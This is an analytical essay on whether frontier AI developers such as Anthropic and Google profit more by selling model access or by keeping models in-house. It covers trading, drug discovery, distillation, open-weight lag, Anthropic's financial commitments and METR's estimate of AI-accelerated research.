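Most of the work that companies buy AI for is different. If an insurer uses Claude to summarize claims, Anthropic loses nothing, because it doesn't sell insurance. A second insurer that does the same will save about as much as the first. Competition may eventually force both to pass the savings on to policyholders, but by then each will need the model to keep up, so both will go on paying for it.

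*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about $13.1 billion of it from businesses that pay by usage. These businesses use the models for jobs such as coding and accounting.

Coding is the main exception, because Anthropic sells its own coding tool, Claude Code, and some of its customers have built competing tools on its models. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Cursor, which was paying for frontier models. Cursor could see which code its users preferred and train its own models on that information, so that it would need the frontier models less.

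A developer therefore has some control over how much it competes with its customers. Every new product it launches turns some customers into competitors and gives it a reason to withhold its best model from them. A developer that owned a law firm, an insurer and a drug company would have many such reasons, but today's developers have few outside software.

### Unlimited work and limited chips

No single market limits a general-purpose model the way price impact limits Medallion. Once the model has done all the useful accounting, it can write software, and doing one job well rarely makes the other less valuable.

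However, the chips that run the model are in limited supply, and a chip being used to serve a customer can't do anything else at the same time. Like Amazon with its Kiva robots, an AI developer should keep chips for its own projects if those projects earn more than selling access would.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much more an in-house business would have to earn. By Kahn's figures, running the models for customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, so each dollar of that spending brought in about $6.80. An in-house business would have to earn more than that per dollar to justify taking chips away from the average customer. Some customers surely bring in much less than the average, so a good in-house project could displace them long before it made sense to close the model to everyone.

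Closing would also free relatively few chips, because Anthropic uses most of its computing power for research. Kahn puts research computing and infrastructure at $9.7 billion for the same six months, about four times the cost of serving customers, though that figure presumably covers more than computing.

Shortages of computing power have pushed developers in different directions. The Chinese developer Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model on July 17, 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot still planned to publish the model's weights by July 27. Moonshot would earn little directly from people who ran K3 on other companies' chips, but the model could spread much further than Moonshot's own chips would allow.

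In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release, saying it was working on safeguards. An observer quoted by Fortune (2026) thought Anthropic probably just lacked the computing power to serve Mythos at scale. By early estimates, the selected companies given access might pay about five times the price of Opus, Anthropic's previous top model. If enough customers will pay such prices, a developer short of chips has a reason to charge more but doesn't have to stop selling.

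The two kinds of limit also have opposite effects on the need for outside money. Renaissance eventually had no use for clients' money in Medallion, but an AI developer short of chips can use customers' money to get more.

### A lead of about three months

Frontier AI differs most from Medallion in how long its owners stay ahead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lead by finding when a closed model on public sale first matched the best open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points on an index of AI progress, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier.

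The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, and it will grow by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. Raschka found that several earlier flagship models were about two to six months behind at launch. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

The lag may be longer for real work. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune their models to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide to in-house use, where problems don't come with published answers either.

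Open models used to trail closed ones by much more. On an average of four tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, almost level with the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Medallion has stayed ahead for more than 30 years, but only by replacing its signals as they faded. An AI developer that stays three months ahead of open models also always has something that others lack, but it has only about three months to earn money from each new ability before an open model offers much the same.

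Trading suits such a short lead because a trade can pay off within hours. Setting up an insurance company would take far longer than three months, and by then existing insurers could have an equally good model. A short lead can still produce something lasting if the law protects the result. A developer whose model discovered a drug could patent it, and the patent would remain valid long after rivals had matched the model.

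Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make their real lead longer. According to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing the model and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. They think competition has since forced developers to release models much sooner. They guess that, for someone working on AI safety, inside access to one company is now worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future.

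### Would closing make the lead longer?

Selling access probably helps competitors catch up through distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Buck and Anders think open-weight models probably owe a lot to distillation, so their makers' own methods may be further behind than the models' test scores suggest. If this is right, a developer that kept its model in-house would gain a longer lead as well as exclusive use of the model.

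In 佘 (2026), *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, Moonshot denies that K3 is a distilled copy of other models and credits its improvement to its own design work. The article also reports that Chinese developers released little of note for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defenses against distillation in 2026 and three US security agencies took up the issue. Many people took this as proof that the developers had depended on distillation. But in late October Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which nearly matched the best American models.

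K3.1 Pro is good evidence that Moonshot can make progress with the defenses in place. It doesn't show that distillation is useless, because Moonshot could have trained on answers that it or others had collected earlier, and the defenses may not work very well. Two months is also a short time for judging an industry in which training a model takes months.

A single developer could not stop distillation by withdrawing its own model. If Anthropic withdrew Claude, a competitor could train on answers from OpenAI's or Google's models, which are nearly as good. Withdrawing a model would substantially increase its developer's lead over such competitors only if the other leading developers withdrew theirs at about the same time, or if the developer were already far ahead of them.

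### Customers, data and licenses

Most industries are much harder to enter than trading. Even if an AI model could do nearly all of an insurer's work, its owner would still need the license, financial reserves, claims records and customers that existing insurers already have. Similarly, a shopping mall's owner could run every coffee shop in the building, but usually prefers to collect rent from people who know the coffee business.

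Developers can buy or build some of what they lack, but doing this in dozens of industries at once would be very hard, as Teece argues for enabling technologies in general. Their best chances outside AI are in businesses where better thinking matters a great deal and customers, licenses and physical assets matter less. Trading and software fit that description fairly well.

Medallion's investors contributed only money, but people who use an AI model also show its developer where it fails. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may gain a clear technical advantage over open ones by training their models directly on feedback from users. A developer that kept its best model in-house could learn only from its own staff and projects. This could be a serious loss if it hoped to use the model in fields where its staff had little experience.

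The cost of turning a model into a product is no longer much of an obstacle to selling it. Unlike Google with Borg, AI developers have already built the software, billing systems and support that customers need. They still have to test each new model and add safeguards before a public release, but that expense is tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in a single quarter.

### Paying for the chips

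Unlike Medallion by 2005, Anthropic is nowhere near able to do without outside money. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company had committed to about $895.4 billion of spending by the end of September 2026, mostly on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments.

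The $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would be about $90 billion a year, compared with annualized revenue of $68 billion. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not anyone uses Claude, but its customers can mostly leave at short notice, and as of June they had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future service. Kahn quotes the company telling investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

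Anthropic does have a lot of cash. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. With its credit line, it had $146.6 billion available at the end of September. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion that quarter, so Anthropic could in principle run for about two years at that rate with no revenue. But its expenses are rising quickly, and lenders and investors would want to know why they should give more money to a company with no sales.

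Investors would also have trouble judging how good a closed developer's models were. At present, they can judge Claude partly by what customers pay for it. A closed developer would have to let investors inspect its secrets or show them profits from its in-house businesses. Trading profits would be good evidence, but a drug program might earn nothing for years.

Anthropic is about to take on more outside owners, the reverse of what Renaissance did. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers shares to the public for the first time. The founders will keep 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, so new shareholders could not outvote them if the founders decided to stop selling Claude. Shareholders could still sell their shares or refuse to buy more, which is a powerful threat to a company with these commitments.

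### Could trading profits replace sales?

The simplest test of the case for closing access is to compare what Anthropic earns by selling it with what Anthropic might earn by trading. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate. All the world's non-bank trading firms together earned about $114.5 billion in 2025.

68 ÷ 114.5 ≈ 59%

So Anthropic would need to take more than half of the industry's revenue to replace its sales with trading. Ending those sales would save the cost of serving customers, which was about 15 percent of revenue in the first half of the year. That would reduce the amount to replace from $68 billion to about $58 billion, which is still half of the industry's revenue.

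This comparison leaves out banks' trading revenue. With it included, Anthropic's $68 billion is only 18 percent of the total. Hedge funds such as Medallion aren't in either figure. The profit-making essay on the Effective Altruism Forum puts the trading industry's revenue at about $200 billion, and Anthropic's $68 billion would be about a third of that. A much better model might also find profitable trades that nobody makes today.

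Other omissions make trading look better than it is. The 2025 total includes gains on private investments such as Jane Street's stake in Anthropic, so part of it comes from a bet on a company that sells AI. 2025 may also have been an unusually good year. According to Hedgeweek, Crisil Coalition Greenwich said it was unclear whether its figures reflected a lasting change or a peak. But Jane Street, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading did even better in the first quarter of 2026, with about $27 billion between them.

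Revenue is also different from profit. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to the investment research firm Sacra, and had an operating loss of $567 million. But most of that spending went into developing models, a cost Anthropic would have whether it sold the models or traded with them. To decide whether to stop selling its models, Anthropic should therefore compare trading profits with the roughly $58 billion that sales bring in after the cost of serving customers.

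Finally, annualizing one quarter assumes that nothing changes. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, and it grew 47 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. If it keeps growing at anything like this pace, trading will soon bring in far too little to replace it, even if banks' trading is included.

### The published case for closing

The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that selling models will not make developers profitable. Customers can switch easily, so no developer can charge much more than its competitors, and open-weight developers catch up in 6 to 12 months. Investors might put in another $250 billion to $500 billion, but after that developers will have to support themselves. The essay concludes that they will keep their best models for themselves and use them in a few very profitable industries, starting with trading. They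 might do this through partnerships or by building their own companies.

The essay's central argument is that the total value of an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. If one firm earns 100, two firms earn 50 between them, or 25 each. This falls between the results of Kyle's model and of Holden and Subrahmanyam's, so the rule is a reasonable guess for trading. The essay also applies the rule to other domains, where it is much weaker. For example, when a second hospital starts using the same model to write up patients' notes, the total time saved doesn't halve.

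Some of the essay's premises also look weaker given later figures. According to Sacra, Anthropic had operating cash flow of $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it can already fund its day-to-day business, though not yet its future commitments. Price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, which is a sign of competition, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

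Fast imitation also limits the gains from in-house use. If open models catch up too quickly for a developer to profit from selling its model, they will catch up just as quickly with whatever the developer does in-house. The essay's argument therefore works only for businesses in which a few months of exclusive use is worth more than a few months of sales. Trading could be one, but the essay names few others.

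Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a newsletter article from July 2026, argues that a developer's best strategy depends on how far ahead it is. If one or two developers have a long lead, they should sell their models at a high markup. If several are essentially tied, they should compete by selling products built on the models. If the lead is narrow, as the article says it is for OpenAI and Anthropic, a developer might do best to keep its newest model in-house and use it to build products that competitors can't match with older models.

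Arora and Fosfuri reach a different result, that a lone owner does better by not selling, because the buyers in their model compete with the owner. A developer with a long lead and no products of its own can sell to everyone without hurting itself, but one that plans to make accounting software has a reason not to help other companies that make it.

The proposal is also less drastic than what Renaissance did. A developer that closed direct access to its model but sold accounting software built on it would still be selling output to outsiders. It would be more like Google, which kept Borg in-house but sold advertising. Closing this way is more likely to be profitable than withdrawing completely, because the developer keeps some customers, along with their money and feedback.

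The weakness of keeping a model exclusive is that the lead lasts only a few months. A product built with the model has to win customers who will stay once competitors have a similar one. This might work for accounting products, because accounting systems are hard to replace. But the developer would give up revenue from every industry to get a head start in one or two.

### Lost sales, other sellers and Altman's promise

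Big Technology concedes that closing off access would probably wipe out the revenue from selling it, just as the companies are preparing to sell shares. Anthropic could limit the loss by selling its previous model and keeping the newest for itself, somewhat as Renaissance does by offering outsiders its slower funds. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue kept its newest model to itself for three months and lost a fifth of its sales to competitors as a result. It would lose $3.4 billion of revenue, or about $2.9 billion after savings on serving customers. To break even by trading, it would have to earn, as a newcomer, nearly three-fifths of what Citadel Securities earns in an average quarter this year.

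A narrower option is to keep only a version of the model trained for trading in-house and continue selling the general one. The developer would then give up sales only to trading firms, the customers who would reduce its trading profits. This looks better than full closure or full release, provided that the special version is better at trading than the general one.

The second objection is that other developers would keep selling their models. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55 points and Opus 5.5 at 58. If Anthropic had stopped selling Opus at the time, many of its customers could have switched to a cheaper model that was nearly as good.

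Under these conditions, a developer that keeps its best models in-house loses revenue to competitors and barely slows the firms it wanted to hold back. Google's likely reason for selling chips to Anthropic applies here too. Buck and Anders expect the pressure to release models to ease if one company pulls clearly ahead, for example because its AI speeds up its own research. A developer confident of its lead could delay releases because customers would have no good substitute.

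OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected the idea of keeping the best AI in-house on principle. In an interview quoted by Big Technology, he said he wanted to put the most capable AI "in everyone's hands" and called the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". He may well mean it, but the promise is easy to keep while selling is also the more profitable choice. Kiva made a similar promise after Amazon bought it, and didn't keep it. OpenAI could also keep its promise through ChatGPT while refusing to sell other companies direct access to the model.

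Anthropic's spending commitments are a firmer guarantee than any statement that it will keep selling to outside customers. As long as it owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing and has no other business large enough to pay for it, it has to sell something to many people.

| Condition | Precedent | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | A second user takes about half of a trading firm's profit | Strong in trading, growing in software, weak in most office work | Selling, except in trading |
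| Capacity | Medallion can use about $10 billion | No limit from any one market, but too few chips | Selling, unless in-house work earns more per chip |
| Secrecy | Medallion has stayed ahead for over 30 years | Open-weight models are about three months behind | Selling |
| Complementary assets | Trading firms need little besides capital | Developers lack most industries' customers, data and licenses | Selling, except in trading and some software |
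| Cost of making a product | Borg would have needed a lot of work | Developers have already built the product | Selling |
| Outside capital | Medallion's staff could fill the fund by 2005 | Anthropic has $895 billion of commitments and is offering shares | Selling |

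## How AI developers already use their models in-house

So far, AI developers have mostly used their models in-house in addition to selling them. Anthropic, for example, has to sell Claude to pay for its chips, but it can use Claude to write its own code while customers use it to write theirs. A trading signal, by contrast, earns Renaissance less once another firm has it.

AI developers use their own models to do AI research, build products that compete with their customers' products, and look for new drugs. In principle, they could also use them to trade in financial markets. Nearly all the public evidence comes from the developers, and the most detailed outside study relied on data that one developer agreed to share.

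### AI research

Research is the in-house use most like Google's internal systems, because the gain goes into the owner's next product. The best evidence on the size of that gain is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

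METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

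The figure dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other developers do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI's share of the increase would be 0.72, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

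Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It therefore treats much of what it knows about speeding up research as a trade secret, even though it sells its models' answers. Jane Street hid the details of its strategy for much the same reason.

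METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than METR's. Its risk report, published in August, put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Anthropic was less certain in the unpublished version that METR read, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found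 it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

Anthropic has reasons both to understate and to overstate how much AI speeds up progress. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, so an estimate slightly below that is convenient. But the company is also about to sell shares, and it benefits from appearing to progress quickly. On November 10 it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

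Anthropic's other figures are harder to interpret. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa's models still suggest that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a big assumption, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

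Surveys of staff are even weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, citing the sample size, the framing of the questions, and earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

Google reported a very different result for its own research in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). The company found that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, though AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google attributed Argon's above-trend test score to more compute and organizational investment.

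On November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). He was explaining how Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran without people.

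The two statements can both be true. AI could help a lot with tuning and debugging, and so with releasing four models in five weeks, without much changing how fast the best model improves each year. Kavukcuoglu was also promoting a product in an interview, while the October report described a measured trend. The report is better evidence, but it came out before three of the four models.

The difference between Anthropic's and Google's figures may be real. Google was behind in AI coding for much of 2026, and a developer with a weaker coding model gets less from using it in-house. According to Turing Post, Google moved John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, to a team trying to catch up in coding. Within months he had left for Anthropic. But the two companies measured different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

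### Why a head start could compound

A model that speeds up AI research helps to build its successor, which may then speed up research even more. MapReduce, by contrast, let Google's engineers improve search faster but did little to help them write a better MapReduce, and Amazon's robots move shelves but do not design new robots.

Suppose a developer and its rival each make one unit of progress a month, and the developer is three units ahead when it finishes a new model at the start of January. The model doubles the research speed of anyone who uses it, and a successor six units better will double that speed again. If the developer keeps both models in-house, it makes six units of progress by the end of March, while the rival makes three. The rival has then caught up with the January model and speeds up too, but by then the developer is using the successor. If the developer instead sells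 access to each model as soon as it is ready, the rival works as fast as the developer.

| Date | Gap if the models stay in-house | Gap if the rival can buy access |
|---|---|---|
| Start of January | 3 | 3 |
| End of March | 6 | 3 |
| End of June | 12 | 3 |

If the owner keeps its models in-house, the rival stays three months behind, but the gap in progress grows because each three months contains more progress than the last. If the rival can buy access, the gap stays at three units of progress, which by the end of June takes about three weeks to close. Three months of exclusive use earns a trading firm three months of extra profit, but in AI research it could also widen the owner's lead, which makes early exclusive use potentially more valuable than in any of the older cases.

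*The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, concludes that a developer has little reason to release an automated researcher that would help its competitors catch up. But several things could stop the gains from compounding as quickly as in the example.

Researchers have to test their ideas, and experiments need chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labor and computing power for experiments matter equally:

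research output ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

If AI makes researchers four times as productive but the number of chips stays the same, research goes only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic.

Progress also comes from computing power, since developers train each model with more of it than the last. Suppose algorithms and computing power used to contribute half a unit of progress each. If computing power still contributes half a unit, algorithms would have to contribute 1.5 units, three times as much as before, to double the total. Cotra estimates that doubling progress requires algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. By the formula, that range means four to nine times as much labor.

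Researchers also make the easiest discoveries first. As research speeds up, they use up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help them more and more just to keep the new pace. Cotra thinks Anthropic may now need its researchers to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, which is close to Cotra's estimate, but people are not very good at estimating how much more productive AI makes them.

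Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Anthropic redacted METR's details on bottlenecks, among other things, so outsiders can't judge how hard METR's staff were able to look for them.

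Even if the gains compound, they don't make a strong case for taking Claude off the market. Anthropic spends about four times as much on research computing as on serving customers, so moving all the customers' chips to research would raise its research computing power by only about 25 percent. In Cotra's model, with the same labor, research would go about 12 percent faster, since √1.25 is about 1.12. In exchange, Anthropic would give up all the revenue that pays for more chips.

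The better argument for closing access is that it would slow competitors down, but for now they could switch to another leading developer's model or use their own. The table assumes a single rival with no other supplier, which no developer faces today.

### Products that compete with customers

Anthropic first used its coding tool, Claude Code, in-house. Staff were using it by November 2024, and the company released a public preview the following February. Its creator, Boris Cherny, later told the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer* that Anthropic had considered keeping it in-house as a competitive advantage. After its release, it became one of the company's main products.

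Anthropic sells both Claude Code and access to the models behind it, just as Amazon runs its own video service and rents servers to Netflix. But an AI model is a much bigger part of a coding tool than servers are of a video service. Anthropic also gets its models at cost, while its customers pay on average several times what it costs to serve them.

That advantage is smaller than it looks when chips are scarce. If Claude Code uses a chip that another customer would have paid for, the real cost to Anthropic is the lost sale. Large customers probably also pay less than average. Still, a developer can use prices to favor its own products without refusing to sell the model to anyone.

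Google has gone further with one coding tool, Gemini for Google. In August 2025, AI Frontiers described it as an assistant trained on Google's private data and offered only to the company's engineers. The case closely resembles that of Borg. An assistant trained on Google's code is much more useful inside the company than outside it, and releasing it might reveal some of that code. Google sells other companies coding tools based on its general models, so it loses few sales by keeping this one in-house.

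### Drug discovery

Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, is the clearest case of an AI developer keeping a model for its own business. It grew out of DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021. DeepMind and Isomorphic introduced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 with a limited web service, and released the model that November for academic use only.

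In February 2026 Isomorphic announced a newer system, its drug design engine. Isomorphic said the engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how drug-like molecules bind to proteins. It published the test results, but not the model or enough detail for others to rebuild it.

Isomorphic also works for outside drug companies. In January 2024 it signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis, which together paid $82.5 million up front and could pay nearly $3 billion in all if the projects succeed. They are paying for potential drugs, much as Medallion's investors paid for returns, and neither needs to receive the model. The partners can also supply what Isomorphic lacks, such as experience in running clinical trials and selling medicines.

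Drug discovery suits in-house use of a model better than most work does, because if two companies use the same model to look for a molecule against the same disease, only the first may get the patent. But trials take years and most potential drugs fail, so it is too early to say whether keeping the model in-house has worked.

Anthropic's plans in biology are less clear. In April 2026 the press reported that it had bought Coefficient Bio, a small start-up using AI in drug research, for about $400 million in stock. Jumper also brought two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, to Anthropic. These moves could be the start of its own drug program, or Anthropic could use the new staff to improve the version of Claude it sells to drug companies.

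### Trading and the reverse case of High-Flyer

Judging by the older cases, trading is the use that firms have the most reason to keep secret, and it is also the one with the least evidence. There is no good public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs a significant business that uses its own frontier models for trading. This doesn't prove that none of them has tried, because a successful trader would have good reason to keep quiet. But US law requires a company offering shares to the public to describe its important businesses, so Anthropic would find it difficult to hide a large trading operation.

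Anthropic has documented the opposite. In July 2025 it launched a version of Claude for financial companies, which helps analysts research investments and build financial models. Many firms can use such a tool without making it useless to each other, as they can with BlackRock's Aladdin.

Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund firm High-Flyer, used machine learning to trade Chinese stocks, and the firm built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips. In 2023 he founded DeepSeek, an AI developer that High-Flyer financed. High-Flyer keeps its trading models private, but DeepSeek publishes the trained parameters of its main AI models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 under a license that lets anyone use it commercially and train other models on R1's answers.

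The same owner therefore made opposite choices for two technologies. A hedge fund that had High-Flyer's signals would take part of its profit, while a company that runs R1 doesn't reduce High-Flyer's trading profit at all. DeepSeek does lose some sales by publishing its models, since other companies can run them for their own customers. Liang said in a 2024 interview that closed technology gives only a temporary advantage in a field changing this fast, and that a company's lasting value is in its people. Publishing also helps attract them, as Google found with its papers.

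High-Flyer has even shared some of its computing systems. In February 2025 DeepSeek published the code of 3FS, a file system that High-Flyer had begun developing in 2019 for its own AI work. Google published a paper about its own file system but kept the code private. High-Flyer had no cloud business or search engine to protect, and a rival fund that used 3FS to store data faster would still have to find its own trading signals.

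### Delayed release and permanent in-house use

Most models that developers use in-house eventually reach customers. The documented gaps range from a few weeks to most of a year.

| Technology | In-house or known to exist by | Released to outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| OpenAI's o1 | About November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months |
| Claude Code | November 2024 | February 2025 (preview) | 3 months |
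| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 (selected companies) | 6 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026 | October 13, 2026 | At least 13 days |
| Gemini for Google | August 2025 | No release known | Apparently permanent |
| Isomorphic's drug design engine | February 2026 | No release known | Apparently permanent |

These dates mark different events. The GPT-4 date is when the main stage of training ended, while the Mythos date, from Anthropic's own account, is when the company's staff first used the model. For Argon, the first date is when *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that the model would be rolling out soon, though Google's staff were presumably using it before then. The date of Argon's general release comes from FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

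A delay in releasing a model doesn't show that the developer wants to keep it for itself. OpenAI spent much of the seven months before GPT-4's release testing the model and making it safer. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything that capable for several months. That could have been because the model was unfinished, too expensive to run, or useful to OpenAI's researchers. To tell why a release was delayed, outsiders would need to know when testing ended and how staff used the model during the delay, and developers rarely publish either.

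Both tools that have apparently stayed in-house are specialized. No developer in the table has permanently kept its best general-purpose model for itself, which fits the financial reasons for selling.

But a series of short delays can give staff a lasting advantage over customers. If a developer releases every model six weeks after its staff start using it, and always has a newer one by then, its staff stay six weeks ahead. At the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, six weeks now brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did before October 2025. Developers could therefore release models sooner than they used to without reducing their head start in capability.
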